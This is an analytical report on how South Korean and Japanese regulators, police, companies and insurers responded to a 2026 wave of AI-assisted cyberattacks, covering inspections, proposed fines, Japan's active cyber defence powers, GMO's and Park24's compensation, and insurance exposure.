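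### Checks on the firms

The Straits Times reported that the FSC had the industry complete a 12-point security self-assessment. This is probably the review of 555 firms in 12 areas that found deficiencies at 130 of them. If so, the true number may well be higher, because firms can't report weaknesses in systems they have forgotten about. Besides missing updates, common faults included a lack of round-the-clock monitoring and poor oversight of software that its makers no longer supported. Shin Jin-chang, the FSC's secretary general, told Park that it was "deeply troubling" to find firms still failing to meet basic requirements after repeated warnings, including those that followed a large breach at Lotte Card in 2025.

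On 19 October the heads of the five largest commercial banks appeared before the National Assembly's audit of the FSS, the first time since 2022 that all five had done so together. Some apologised and some promised more spending on security. Hana's chief executive said the bank would fully compensate customers for any losses, though the bank had not confirmed any (Lee, 2026, *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks*).

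The regulators' tone hardened in November. FSC chairman Lee Eog-weon said on 5 November that chief executives were directly responsible for security and that he would hold them to account for serious failures. *이억원 "보안은 CEO 책임"⋯금융권 연쇄 해킹에 경영진 정조준* (도, 2026) reports his complaint that breaches had continued after the instructions of 4 October, and that some firms had been breached even after an attack on another company in their group. Some of the breaches reported after 4 October may have begun earlier, so the later reports don't prove that firms ignored him. Daishin Securities is harder to excuse, because it noticed its intruder almost two weeks after the instructions.

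The FSC then began the inspection of outside connections at about 580 firms, with deadlines at the end of November and December. It differs from the October exercise in several ways. Firms have to record what they checked and why they reached each conclusion, and the FSS and the Financial Security Institute will visit those whose checks look careless or reveal a serious weakness. Firms must cut unnecessary connections at once. If they keep one they can't fully secure, they have to add other safeguards, and the chief executive is responsible for it. After any later breach, regulators will ask whether the firm carried out the inspection and fixed the problems it found.

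On 18 November the FSC proposed to make some of this permanent. Firms with at least 2 trillion won in assets and 300 permanent employees would have to test for vulnerabilities twice a year instead of once, and every firm covered by the Electronic Financial Transactions Act would have to find and list all its IT systems (류, 2026, *대형 금융사 보안점검 연 2회로 늘린다…모든 IT자산 관리대상에*).

The inventory is probably the more valuable of the two, because a second annual test would not cover a system missing from the list. The proposal also leaves a gap, because the Act does not apply to cryptocurrency firms or online investment lenders, among others, according to a statement by FSS governor Lee Chan-jin on 3 November. Both kinds of firm had lost money to thieves that autumn. Lee planned to include them in the inspection, but that would be a single event and would not place them under a permanent legal duty.

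### The police investigation

The police began a preliminary inquiry on 1 October, when the first news reports appeared, and collected logs from the breached firms. On 6 October they opened a formal case for suspected violations of the law on information and communications networks and assigned it to four teams from the national cyberterrorism unit, according to *경찰, 금융권 해킹 정식 수사…4개팀·28명 전담팀 투입* (임, 2026). Three days later they added 15 specialists in digital forensics and international cooperation, bringing the total to 43.

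The Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, which opened on 2 October during the breaches, might take over the case. It can demand the transfer of cases that count as serious crimes. Hacking "electronic financial infrastructure" can qualify, so the police asked the FSC whether the breached systems met that definition. The answer is unclear because the intruders mostly entered support systems.

The police said that transferring the case to the agency could not cause delays or confusion, because they would investigate until the handover and the agency would do so afterwards (서, 2026, *경찰, 금융권 해킹 수사팀 43명으로 확대…국제공조 수사 본격화*). This makes clear who is in charge at any time, but a new team would still have to learn the case and take over contacts with foreign police.

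Contacts with other countries matter because the main evidence is abroad. The police said they were working with other countries to block attack servers, but did not name the countries. There is no public record of a specific request to China or Hong Kong, although CrowdStrike placed the attacker's main server in Hong Kong and the possible suspect in Guangdong. Police often keep such requests confidential, so one may have been made.

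Korean law applies to someone who breaks into a Korean bank from abroad, but Korean police cannot enforce it there. They can ask a foreign hosting company to shut down a server, which it can do within hours if it chooses to cooperate. To get records of who rented the server, police usually have to make a formal request, and the company may delete the records before that request goes through. To have a suspect arrested, they need the help of the government of the country where the suspect lives. If the suspect is a Chinese citizen in China, Chinese law forbids extradition, so any trial would have to take place there.

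Lim Jong-in, a former presidential adviser on cybersecurity, told Lee (*Fines won't fix problem*, 2026) that AI agents are nearly impossible to track by conventional means because they leave almost no traces and know how investigators work. The Korean case doesn't support this well, because the attacker's AI tools saved long records of their actions, which the attacker left exposed. The FBI also found that ARTEX produces conspicuous traffic. Lim's advice to concentrate on prevention for now is still sound, since identifying an attacker may not lead to an arrest.

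As of 8 December, there was no public record of an arrest.

### Fines and compensation

The Korean authorities have much more power over the banks than over the attacker. The Personal Information Protection Act requires organisations to notify affected people within 72 hours of learning of a leak, and allows fines of up to 3% of total revenue. After a series of large breaches in 2025, the National Assembly raised that ceiling to 10% for the most serious cases, such as repeated violations. The Electronic Financial Transactions Act covers the security of financial firms' systems and requires the firms to report intrusions to the FSC without delay. Its ceiling for fines is lower, but a bill before the Assembly would raise it to 3% of revenue.

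Legislators had been slow to amend this law. In November 2025, Yoo Dong-soo, a Democratic Party member, proposed an amendment to increase firms' investment in security. A committee referred it to a subcommittee in March 2026, but the subcommittee had not discussed it by the time of the attacks, according to *해킹 예상됐는데… 보안강화법 10개월째 국회 표류* (구, 2026).

On 3 November, the FSS governor backed the 3% fine and said he wanted it to apply without exception when a breach resulted from poor basic controls or neglected vulnerabilities (성, 2026, *이찬진, 금융사 '해킹' CEO 책임 강조⋯'매출 3%' 과징금 추진*). On 24 November, the subcommittee failed to agree on how to calculate the fine and when to exempt a firm (전, 2026, *국회 정무위, 해킹 금융사 '매출 3% 과징금' 법안 결론 못 내…내달 재논의*). It failed again on 8 December, with the exemptions still in dispute (김 and 서, 2026, *금융사 해킹 때 ‘매출 3% 과징금’… 면책 이견에 또 불발*).

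The ruling Democratic Party wants to base the fine on a company's total revenue. The opposition People Power Party fears that this would be excessive, and the alternative is to count only related revenue, according to 이데일리's *금융사 해킹 과징금 3% 전금법…전체 매출 vs 관련 매출* (2026). The choice could matter more than the percentage. Suppose a bank has annual revenue of 10 trillion won, including 200 billion won from loans arranged by brokers. If someone breaks into the brokers' portal, the maximum fine of 3% would be 300 billion won based on total revenue, but 6 billion won if "related" means the brokers' business.

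A fine based on total revenue gives a large bank a reason to secure even its minor systems. But the fine can also be far out of proportion to the harm. KB Kookmin, for example, first counted only 119 affected customers. In June, the government's ombudsman for foreign investors warned that the burden would probably be heavier for foreign financial firms with large revenues (박, 2026, *금융권 개인정보 유출, 매출 3% 과징금” 법안에 글로벌도 우려*).

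Lim objected to relying on fines at all. "Companies that suffer hacking attacks are victims, too," he said, and they differ widely in their budgets and skills. This is a good argument against fining every company that suffers a breach, but a weaker one against the governor's version, which would punish a firm for leaving a known fault unrepaired. The exemptions are therefore the most important part of the bill. Overly generous exemptions could let a firm avoid a fine by producing paperwork that shows it ran the required checks. But if the exemptions are too narrow, a firm that took reasonable care could face the same fine as a careless one, and would have less reason to look hard for breaches it might then have to report.

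Financial firms pay for their own supervision, and the governor was also considering having the FSS charge firms with poor security more. This measure would not have to wait for the bill.

Two other proposals would compensate customers for losses. The FSC plans a law that would make financial firms cover part of the losses from voice phishing (telephone fraud) even when they were not at fault. This would help customers affected by the bank breaches, because a phishing victim can rarely prove which leak gave the caller their details. A separate bill would make cryptocurrency exchanges compensate users for hacking losses regardless of fault, according to *디지털자산 거래소, 해킹·전산장애땐 과실 없어도 배상* (한 and 임, 24 November 2026). Neither proposal covers people whose data leaked but who lost no money.

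The table compares what the authorities announced with what they are publicly known to have done.

| Measure | Announced | Position on 8 December |
|---|---|---|
| Extra staff and money | 6 October | No published amount |
| Month of anti-fraud measures | 6 October | Began the same day |
| Larger police team | 9 October | 43 investigators, no known arrests |
| Inspection of about 580 firms | 5 November | First deadline past, second on 31 December |
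| Testing twice a year, full inventories | 18 November | Proposed |
| Fines of up to 3% of revenue | Backed by the FSS on 3 November | Stalled in subcommittee |
| Shared liability for voice phishing | 5 November | Planned |
| No-fault compensation by cryptocurrency exchanges | 24 November | Not on the subcommittee's agenda, according to 전 |

In October, an analyst at Fitch predicted regulatory penalties, but as of 8 December there was no public record of a fine against any of the breached banks. This is unsurprising after two months, because regulators must first establish what each bank did wrong.

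### AI defence and basic maintenance

Korean regulators want firms to answer AI attacks with AI defences. *이찬진 금감원장 "AI 해킹, AI로 대응···금융권 보안 투자 확대 유도"* (김, 2026) reports that the FSS governor made this case to the National Assembly on 19 October and set out plans for regular vulnerability checks and more simulated attacks. The FSC also promised smaller firms a "one-stop AI defence service" that would search constantly for weaknesses and suggest fixes. Lim wanted to go further, with a task force led by the president's office to build a Korean security platform. Its AI would monitor users' behaviour and change their access rights in real time.

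Critics doubted that the regulators' existing approach worked. 최 (2026), in *당근·채찍 썼지만 무용지물*, noted that the regulators had held repeated meetings since 2025 and tried both penalties and incentives without preventing the attacks. 구 reported that their guidelines on AI threats had proved useless in practice. The regulators replied that firms had not done enough to follow their advice. Both complaints can be right, because if firms ignored the advice for a year, the regulators should probably have inspected them sooner.

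AI can do part of the neglected maintenance. An agent can search for forgotten web pages and test them every night, which few small firms could pay people to do. But people still have to install updates, replace unsupported software or tell the sales department that its portal is closing. A firm with nobody on duty at night may not see a warning until morning, unless it lets the software block intruders by itself. Lim's platform would probably help more against stolen passwords than against SQL injection, which can let an intruder reach the data without logging in.

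The push for AI defence also conflicts with an older safeguard, the rule that Korean financial firms must keep their internal networks separate from the internet. The rule makes it hard for them to use AI services that run on outside servers. In May, after a meeting about the risks from Anthropic's Mythos model, the FSC announced that it would relax the rule (FSC, *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector*, 2026). AI security tests had begun under emergency exemptions by July, when the FSC's chairman outlined plans to lift the rule eventually (파이낸셜뉴스, 2026). By early November, a task force was discussing removing it completely.

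There is no public evidence that the exemptions contributed to the breaches, and the intruders used systems that were open to the outside anyway. Separation may have helped keep them out of the core ledgers. Regulators can exempt particular AI tools without abandoning the rule, but it would make sense to loosen it no further until firms have finished checking their unlisted systems, which they must do by 31 December.

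## Japan's response

On 9 October, Masaaki Taira called the attacks a "national cyberspace emergency". Taira was Japan's first minister for cybersecurity and now heads the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's cybersecurity body. Government officials briefed the body on the series of leaks the same day. The body finished its proposals on 20 October and took them to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi on 23 October, according to 春夏冬's *自民サイバー戦略本部、高市首相に提言* (2026).

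The party wanted the prime minister's office to run a "cyber response headquarters" that would meet soon after a serious attack and direct every ministry. The party warned of "AI cyber saturation attacks", in which AI exploits so many weaknesses at once that defenders can't keep up.

Several of the proposals fit the autumn breaches well. The party wanted the privacy regulator to act without hesitation, inspecting companies and issuing orders, when a company reports a large leak late or plays it down. It also wanted limits on how long companies may keep images of identity documents, and a safe way to contact victims, because criminals can fake leak notices.

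The party also wanted quantum encryption, which is poorly suited to stopping these attacks. It protects data from eavesdroppers in transit but would not stop an intruder from extracting a database through a website. The communications ministry has nevertheless requested 28.8 billion yen for quantum communication in the next fiscal year, nearly three times what the government set aside in November for emergency measures against cyberattacks.

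The party asked the government to consider two measures that would affect everyone in Japan: making the national identity card compulsory, and using data about purely domestic communications if foreign traffic proved insufficient. The party's own announcement left out the communications proposal.

The prime minister's office recorded that Takaichi had received the document, but not how she replied. Three days later she held the first meeting of a new group of ministers on cybersecurity. The group does some of the coordination the party had asked for, though she may have planned the group before she received the document.

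### Active cyber defence

Japan already had active cyber defence powers, which let the state monitor communications data and disable attackers' servers before or during an attack. Parliament created these powers in two acts on 16 May 2025, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Act 42 covers incident reporting, communications data and oversight. Act 43 amends older laws so that the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, can break into servers.

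The powers come into force in stages:

- **1 July 2025:** the government reorganised its central cybersecurity bodies, creating the National Cybersecurity Office.
- **1 April 2026:** it set up an independent oversight commission.
- **1 October 2026:** the reporting duties and the power to disable servers took effect.
- **By 23 November 2027:** the powers to collect communications data must take effect.

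The November date is only the latest the law allows for the new data powers to start, although Recorded Future, an American security company, also gives it as the actual start date. Until the powers take effect, the government can disable an attack server but can't use them to help find one.

The software engineer who blogs as Jxck describes how the police would do this in *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか* (2026), roughly "What active cyber defence is and isn't". Specially trained officers get approval from the oversight commission, then enter the server remotely and stop or delete the malicious software. The law treats this like entering a house after hearing a scream, and the officers don't need a court warrant or have to warn the server's owner. If the case is urgent enough, they can act first and notify the commission afterwards.

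That speed is useful against attackers who rent a server for a few days, but it also means that the server's owner, who may be innocent, can't object in advance. Jxck gives the example of a US operation against Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group. US officials deleted malware from ordinary people's routers that the group had taken over.

The police normally take the lead, even when the server is abroad. The Self-Defense Forces can join them, even in peacetime, against sophisticated, organised attacks backed by a foreign government, but only on the prime minister's order.

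Parliament wrote the law mainly to protect the government and critical infrastructure. Designated operators, such as power and water companies, have to tell the government about their important systems and report attacks on them. The payment service PayPay is a designated operator, but most web businesses aren't. A restaurant chain that loses millions of customer records must inform the privacy regulator but does not have to report the loss under this law.

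Recorded Future expects attackers to turn to undesignated suppliers, foreign subsidiaries and individual employees as the government becomes better able to monitor the designated firms. Many of the autumn's victims were suppliers or subsidiaries of this kind, but attackers were already targeting them before the reporting duties began, so these breaches can't confirm the prediction.

### The secrecy of communications

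Article 21 of Japan's constitution guarantees the secrecy of communications, and the law limits what the government can collect. According to Jxck, officials may examine information such as IP addresses and message headers without consent, but may not read the messages. At least one end of the communication must be outside Japan. An infrastructure operator can also agree to share its foreign traffic without asking or notifying the senders. The oversight commission supervises both methods.

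Excluding domestic traffic means officials cannot see some attacks controlled from abroad. If an attacker abroad takes over a home router in Osaka and uses it to attack a website in Tokyo, the attack itself never crosses the border. Officials could see only the attacker's instructions to the router, and only if they knew to look for them.

It is hard to tell how much this gap matters. Recorded Future reports that 99.4% of the attack packets (small units of internet traffic) that Japanese agencies observed came from foreign addresses. That suggests the gap is small, but mass scanning dominates a packet count, and a careful intruder who rents one Japanese server adds almost nothing to it.

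On 6 November Takaichi told Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister for cybersecurity, to study amending the law so the government could gather more information about attacks on Japan. She also asked for a study of how the National Cybersecurity Office might monitor suspicious traffic to private companies. Four days later Furukawa said the government was only beginning to study the use of domestic traffic, according to 日本時事新聞's *国内で完結する通信を分析対象にするか「これから検討」* (2026).

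Yuichiro Tamaki, who leads the opposition Democratic Party for the People, said on 27 October that the system might already be obsolete and proposed an "Active Cyber Defence 2.0", as 日本時事新聞's *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起 攻撃型AIに備える「2.0」* (2026) reported. He argued that attackers can use AI without the restrictions that bind defenders. He may be right, but the law was less than four weeks old and the government had not yet started collecting the data meant to support it.

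### GMO's request

In a stock exchange filing on 24 October, GMO Internet Group asked the state to trace, block and neutralise the servers of the attackers who had broken into its service for currency traders. GMO said this would be the first use of the powers, Stan reported.

GMO is not a designated infrastructure operator. Its chief executive, Masatoshi Kumagai, acknowledged this on his blog the next day but asked the government to consider the effect on people's lives instead of the company's formal category. He argued that the service connected to more than 70 financial firms and that the attackers were holding the public's financial assets hostage. *GMO熊谷代表「社内ホワイトハッカーが事前に指摘」も対策遅れ、国に「能動的サイバー防御」要請 「責任転嫁では」SNSで批判も* (岡田, 2026) summarises his case.

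The missing designation probably doesn't rule out help, because designation determines who has to report attacks. The police power, as Jxck describes it, depends on whether leaving a server alone would be dangerous and whether the need is urgent. Unauthorised trades in thousands of customers' accounts could plausibly meet that test.

But GMO had no right to such help. Jxck points out that burglary victims report the crime to the police but don't order a roadblock. A company can likewise report an attack, and the authorities then decide what to do. Kumagai wrote that he understood this and was offering the government a suggestion.

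Taira thought the answer depended on whether the attack was a crime or a threat to national security. He told 蔵前 and 伊藤 (2026), in *【平将明･自民サイバー本部長に聞く(中)】｢約80億円要求｣GMOへの攻撃…国にできることは､経営者の責任は*, that active cyber defence was basically for national security, but that the boundary was becoming blurred. He gave the example of a 2023 ransomware attack that stopped container traffic at the port of Nagoya for about three days. Observers blamed a Russian-linked criminal group, but if a state had been behind the attack, it would also have been a security matter. By this reasoning, the suspected North Korean link would strengthen GMO's case, which is another reason for someone other than GMO to confirm it.

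Even a successful operation might have achieved little. Disabling a server would not have recovered data the attackers had copied elsewhere, and they could have used the stolen trading logins from a new server within hours. Brokers could protect customers better by cancelling those logins. An operation would have been most useful if it had caught the attackers while they were placing orders, or if police had found evidence of who they were.

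There is no public record of a direct answer from the government. On 26 October Takaichi said that once the facts of an attack were clear, the government would choose among all its options, including neutralising servers. She did not mention GMO, according to the official record of the ministers' first meeting, *サイバーセキュリティに関する関係閣僚会議* (2026). Jxck notes that the authorities don't announce such operations, so their silence doesn't prove that they took no action.

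The communications ministry asked telecom companies, through an industry association, to block a website linked to the attack, according to *Japan Govt Seeks Website Block after GMO Cyberattack* (2026), a Jiji Press dispatch. The companies did not disclose whether they had complied. Blocking even one site can infringe the secrecy of communications, because a telecom company has to check where all its users are going to stop the ones trying to reach that site.

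### Whether GMO was shifting blame

Many people on social media accused Kumagai of turning his company's poor security into a national problem. They could point to the blog post in which he had made his case to the government. In it, he acknowledged the earlier internal warnings and explained that staff had acted on them cautiously because they were weighing other priorities and the risk of interrupting the service.

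The attackers claimed on their website that all the rented servers shared an administrator account, and that by default the drives on a customer's own computer were visible from the server. These would be basic faults, but GMO did not disclose the weaknesses, so outsiders can't check the claims.

Kumagai also called the attack a symbol of an age in which AI finds weaknesses and breaks in by itself. Critics pointed out that he had offered no evidence that the attackers used AI. His description made the breach sound harder to prevent than it may have been.

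The government may still have had reason to step in despite GMO's negligence, because the traders had not chosen GMO's settings and some were losing money. It could have protected them and penalised the company afterwards.

### The emergency package and the cyber rescue team

On 6 November ministers adopted an emergency package of measures. It attributes many of the recent leaks to basic security failures, such as unpatched known vulnerabilities and badly configured websites, at the companies or their contractors. It adds that AI now lets attackers exploit such gaps quickly and on a large scale.

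The cabinet took about 10 billion yen (roughly $63 million) from its reserves. According to Jxck's *「サイバーセキュリティ緊急対策パッケージ」の中身* (2026), 4.1 billion yen is for police equipment, 3.8 billion for the security of the Digital Agency's systems and 2 billion for AI checks of important government systems. Almost all of the money is for the state's own systems and police, so private companies will benefit mainly through better investigations.

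The package also includes a team of government and private specialists, provisionally named the "public-private cyber rescue team", who would help breached organisations with their first response. According to Jiji Press's *「サイバー救援隊」創設へ* (2026), an organisation would have to request help and urgently need it. The government plans to set up the team's secretariat by the end of March 2027, too late to help the organisations attacked in autumn 2026.

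For the most serious cases, ministers plan a joint response team of officials, police and military personnel, who would go to a victim if it agreed. A separate police unit would preserve logs early in an investigation. This could help, because companies that hurry to restore their systems can destroy the evidence of how the attackers got in.

On 27 November the National Cybersecurity Office launched an outreach team to contact organisations that seem likely to be attacked. 日本時事新聞's *国家サイバー統括室に「アウトリーチ・チーム」発足* (2026) reports that the team asks about suspicious emails and website disruptions, and checks whether the organisation looks for and manages vulnerabilities. The team also helps arrange threat hunting, a search for signs that an intruder is already inside.

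Contacting organisations before a breach is sensible, but the team will have only a few dozen people, far fewer than the number of organisations that were reporting leaks each month. The government has not published how it chooses whom to contact, or how an organisation can check that a caller is from the team. Criminals could easily pose as team members and ask about a company's security.

Takaichi also wants infrastructure operators to report attacks within hours if possible and the same day at the latest, according to the official record of the ministers' second meeting (2026). On the day ministers adopted the package, the head of the National Police Agency ordered a joint investigation of the large data leaks, as すまほん!!'s *AIにはAIで対抗を* (2026) reported.

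| Measure | Status | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling attack servers | Law | In force since 1 October |
| Reports by designated operators | Law | In force since 1 October |
| Collecting data on foreign communications | Law | Must start by 23 November 2027 |
| About 10 billion yen for police and government systems | Budgeted | Taken from reserves on 6 November |
| Outreach team | Government decision | Launched on 27 November |
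| Cyber rescue team and joint response team | Government decision | Planned by the end of March 2027 |
| Same-day reporting of attacks | Proposed | A goal set by the prime minister |
| Using data on domestic communications | Proposed | Early study |
| Compulsory identity card | Proposed | A party request for the government to consider |

### Advice to companies and local governments

The National Cybersecurity Office issued a notice on 5 November urging companies to take basic precautions on websites and mobile apps. It warned that attackers might be combining low-risk weaknesses to get in, which is a problem for companies that fix only the weaknesses rated most serious.

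The government also wants companies to delete personal data they don't need, and the privacy regulator aims to revise its data protection guidelines in January. By the end of the year, the cyber office plans to give manuals and detection tools to companies able to do their own threat hunting. Smaller firms will have to rely on an existing subsidised help service, which the government intends to expand.

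As early as 6 October, Furukawa asked the public to stop reusing passwords and to turn on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login (林, 2026, *相次ぐ不正アクセス受け、古川デジタル相がコメント*). These habits limit what a thief can do with a stolen password, but customers can't stop someone from copying a company's database.

For local governments, the most urgent problem was disaster warnings. After the breach at Arcadia, internal affairs minister Hisayuki Fujii asked them to keep more than one channel for sending warnings. The need for a backup became clear later that month, when disaster and evacuation information was unavailable through SoftBank's emergency alert messages for 88 hours while the company dealt with a flaw in the programming language PHP, according to 日本時事新聞.

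The ruling party wanted the government to ask local authorities to list all their websites, including those run by contractors, and to consider taking vulnerable ones offline until they are fixed. Fujii promised information and support for AI-based vulnerability checks. Taking a town's website offline may protect residents' data but leave them without information they need, so the town needs to arrange another way to provide it first.

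### Cooperation with South Korea

It is unclear whether Japan and South Korea have compared evidence about the attacks. Takaichi said on 26 October that Japan would work with allies, like-minded countries and foreign agencies to identify attackers, but she did not name South Korea. Japan Today's *Takaichi vows swift response to wave of cyberattacks* described this work as joining global efforts. The emergency package calls for closer relations with partner countries through conferences and joint exercises, which could lead to joint investigations.

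South Korean police did not name their foreign partners either, and there is no public evidence that the Korean authorities took part in JPCERT/CC's investigation of attack servers.

The two police forces are probably best placed to compare the cases. South Korean authorities linked some of the addresses behind the early bank attacks to Japan, so Japanese police could ask the hosting companies which customers rented those servers and compare those customers with the one behind the ARTEX server.

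## What companies and insurers paid and changed

GMO Internet Group expects the breach of its service for currency traders to cost about 3.05 billion yen (roughly $19 million). Park24, which runs car parks and the car-sharing service Times Car, expects to lose 5.5 billion yen ($35 million) from a September breach. No public evidence ties either breach to ARTEX, so these are costs of the wider wave of cyberattacks in Japan. The two companies face different kinds of costs, because GMO's customers lost money, while Park24's are only known to have lost data.

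### GMO's bill

By 13 November customers had claimed 2.99 billion yen for losses on 2,943 accounts, according to *GMO Cyberattack Impact Estimated at 3.05 B. Yen* (2026), a Jiji Press dispatch. That averages about 1 million yen per account. GMO promised to cover only the trading losses it could verify, so it may pay less than customers claimed.

GMO is also paying 5,000 yen to every customer of the service, including those who lost nothing. Japanese companies often make such consolation payments as an apology, separately from any compensation. GMO estimates that the payments will cost up to 130 million yen, which is consistent with the more than 26,000 cases reported by the Associated Press.

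Customers whose data the attackers published can get more. *GMO不正アクセス、犯人が顧客情報を公開 特別見舞金は上限300万円、懸賞金100万ドル* (春夏冬, 2026) lists 10,000 yen for names and contact details, 15,000 yen for financial or login information, and 25,000 yen for especially private data, with a cap of 3 million yen per publication. In mid-November, GMO expected to make at most one such payment.

Together these items come to about 3.12 billion yen, slightly more than GMO's estimate of the total, so the company probably does not expect to pay every claim in full. The final cost will probably be higher than the estimate, which seems to include little for investigators' fees, lost customers or a new system. GMO has decided not to restart the old platform, and customers who move to its replacement get six months free.

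The attackers had demanded about 7.9 billion yen, more than twice GMO's estimate. GMO would have had to compensate customers for the earlier trades even if it had paid the attackers, so this comparison does not show that refusing was cheaper.

GMO Internet Group's chairman, Masatoshi Kumagai, will lose 30% of his pay for three months from December, and three other executives will lose 20% or 25%, according to EconoTimes' *GMO Internet Group Cuts Chairman's Pay 30% After Cloud Breach* (2026).

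### Park24's 3,000 yen

Park24 is paying 3,000 yen only to people whose identity documents the intruder copied. Investigators found signs that 1,464,800 encrypted images of documents such as driving licences had left its systems, along with 6,628,007 records containing names, addresses and other details (春夏冬, 2026, *タイムズカー情報漏えい、免許証画像146万件流出でお見舞金3000円 特損55億円*). The intruder accessed another 891,602 images, but Park24 is not paying for those because investigators found no sign that they had left.

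On 1 December the company began telling eligible people how to claim. Current members can choose cash or car-sharing credit, while former members get cash, according to セカヤサAIブログ's *タイムズカー、個人情報漏えい対象者へお見舞金3,000円の受け取り案内を12月1日から順次開始* (2026). Payment isn't automatic, so some people will probably never claim it.

Makino, a Tokyo lawyer recruiting claimants for a group lawsuit, wrote that 3,000 yen falls far short of the victims' losses. He also objected that people whose other details leaked get nothing, as オオツ (2026) reported in *タイムズカー情報漏えい、お見舞金3000円と発表 集団訴訟へ弁護士が来週会見*.

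春夏冬 argued that Park24 should pay more because it still expected a net profit of 38.5 billion yen, or about 26,000 yen for each copied image, and had not cut its dividend. This shows that the company could afford more, but not how much harm the leak did. The cost of a new licence is a better comparison. Tokyo charges 2,600 yen to reissue one, and the holder has to go in person on a weekday. However, the Tokyo police do not list a data leak among the reasons for reissuing a licence, and a new one would not remove the old image from the thief's files.

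Past cases suggest that victims would not win much more in court. Damages for distress after earlier Japanese leaks came to a few thousand yen, according to *《タイムズカー情報流出》慰謝料は過去事例で数千円* (細川, 2026). By that standard 3,000 yen is an ordinary offer, and claimants who accept it avoid legal fees. But low awards don't prove that the harm is small, particularly when someone could use a licence image to impersonate its owner.

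### A worked example

Park24 published enough figures to estimate what different levels of payment would cost. The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- Each image belongs to a different person. Park24 has not confirmed this, but in September it thought images from about 1.6 million accounts might have leaked, so the two numbers are probably close.
- Each of the 6,628,007 records also belongs to a different person.
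- Everyone who is eligible claims.
- Car-sharing credit costs Park24 its full face value. It probably costs less, since some of the cars would otherwise stand idle.

The table compares each total with the 39.5 billion yen of recurring profit that Park24 forecast for the year to October 2026. Recurring profit excludes one-off items and tax. It is a better yardstick here than net profit, which Park24 had forecast at 44 billion yen before the breach. Tax normally makes net profit lower than recurring profit, but a deferred tax gain, mentioned in a notice listed in Park24's *IR News* (2026), may explain why the net forecast was higher. The recurring forecast is also closer to the previous year's 34.2 billion yen, reported in Park24's annual securities report.

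| Payment | Calculation | Total | Share of recurring profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park24's actual offer | 1,464,800 × 3,000 yen | 4.39 billion yen | 11% |
| The same amount for every leaked record | 6,628,007 × 3,000 yen | 19.88 billion yen | 50% |
| GMO's 5,000 yen for every leaked record | 6,628,007 × 5,000 yen | 33.14 billion yen | 84% |

The actual offer makes up about 80% of the 5.5 billion yen that Park24 set aside, leaving about 1.1 billion for its other costs. The total therefore depended more on whom the company chose to pay than on the cost of the investigation.

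A hypothetical insurance policy that covered Park24's consolation payments up to a limit of 1 billion yen would pay less than a quarter of the cost of the actual offer, and about 5% of the cost of paying 3,000 yen for every record.

### Shares, sales and fines

GMO's shares fell 11% on the morning of 26 October, the first trading day after it disclosed the ransom demand, while the wider Tokyo market was flat. The company had been worth $2.6 billion at the previous close, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest's *บริษัทญี่ปุ่นเร่งจ่ายชดเชยลูกค้า* (2026). The fall therefore took about $290 million off its value, roughly 15 times GMO's later estimate of the cost. Investors may have expected customers to leave, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of a lasting loss.

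Park24 noticed "a certain effect" on its membership numbers just after it announced the breach, but its daily sales held up. It kept its annual sales forecast of 411 billion yen.

Reports of the two companies' estimates do not mention any fine. South Korean regulators had not publicly fined any of the breached banks by 8 December, but fines could cost the banks more than compensation. Paying all 25,000 affected Shinhan customers at Park24's rate would cost 75 million yen, or less than half a million dollars.

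Hana Bank promised to cover its customers' losses, but no Korean bank is publicly known to have offered a fixed sum like GMO's or Park24's. Karen Wu of Fitch wrote in October that the breaches had not yet caused material financial losses. She expected penalties, customer compensation and higher security spending across the sector, according to The Straits Times.

### What cyber insurance covers

A typical cyber policy has two parts. One covers the company's own losses after a breach, such as the cost of hiring investigators, notifying customers, running a call centre and restoring data, as well as income lost while systems are down. The other covers legal defence and damages when customers or business partners make claims against the company. Both usually have an excess, which the company pays itself, and a limit on the total payout.

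Cover for lost income also normally starts only after a waiting period of several hours. A policy may set much lower limits for particular costs, including consolation payments and ransoms.

GMO's case shows why an insured company can still pay much of the bill. Some cyber policies exclude stolen money, which companies insure under a separate crime policy. Few cyber policies pay for a system better than the one that failed, so GMO might have to fund most of its rebuilding. An insurer may also refuse a claim if the company hid a known weakness when it applied for cover. Whether GMO's internal warning would affect its claim depends on what the insurer asked and how GMO answered.

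Many policies also exclude war and some attacks by states. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London, a large specialist insurance market, has required its insurers to exclude, at a minimum, state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Thefts from one company's currency traders would fall far short of that. Other policies may use broader wording, so blaming North Korea could give an insurer grounds to dispute a claim.

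Reports of GMO's and Park24's estimates don't mention insurance, so it is unclear whether either company expects a payout. South Korean privacy law requires many companies that hold personal data to buy liability insurance or set money aside for claims.

### One supplier, hundreds of claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent. A fire in Osaka does not make one in Sapporo more likely, so an insurer can use premiums from many clients to pay the few who have a fire each year.

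Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, and each has a 1% chance per year of a breach that costs 100 million yen. The insurer should expect about ten claims a year, or 1 billion yen. If the breaches are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is well under 1%. That chance is higher if many clients share a supplier, because one breach there can lead to many claims at once.

Now suppose all 1,000 clients use the same cloud company, which has a 1% chance per year of a breach that affects every client. The average cost is still 1 billion yen a year, but the insurer will pay nothing in most years and 100 billion yen in a bad one. Premiums that cover only the average cost would not be enough in a bad year, so the insurer needs a large reserve or its own insurance.

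In October, a ransomware attack on IDC Frontier disrupted 495 companies and municipalities, and a breach at Arcadia affected nearly 800 organisations. Insurers can reduce their exposure to such breaches by setting lower limits for losses that begin at a supplier, or by not insuring too many clients of the same cloud company. Both are hard to do well because a client may not know which suppliers its own suppliers use.

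The supplier's insurance may not help its clients much either. If a supplier with 495 affected clients had a liability limit of 500 million yen (another invented figure), its policy would cover about 1 million yen per client.

AI agents may cause similar clusters of claims among companies that share no supplier. An attacker who finds a flaw in one online shop can send agents to look for it in hundreds of others within days. Insurers could then face many claims at once from clients whose risks had seemed independent.

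### Matching the remedy to the failure

The Macnica post advised companies to start by listing their public websites and apps, the systems connected to them, and the personal data they hold. The next measures depended on the breach.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| List every exposed system | Some Korean financial firms may have been running systems missing from their inventories | Someone still has to secure the systems on the list |
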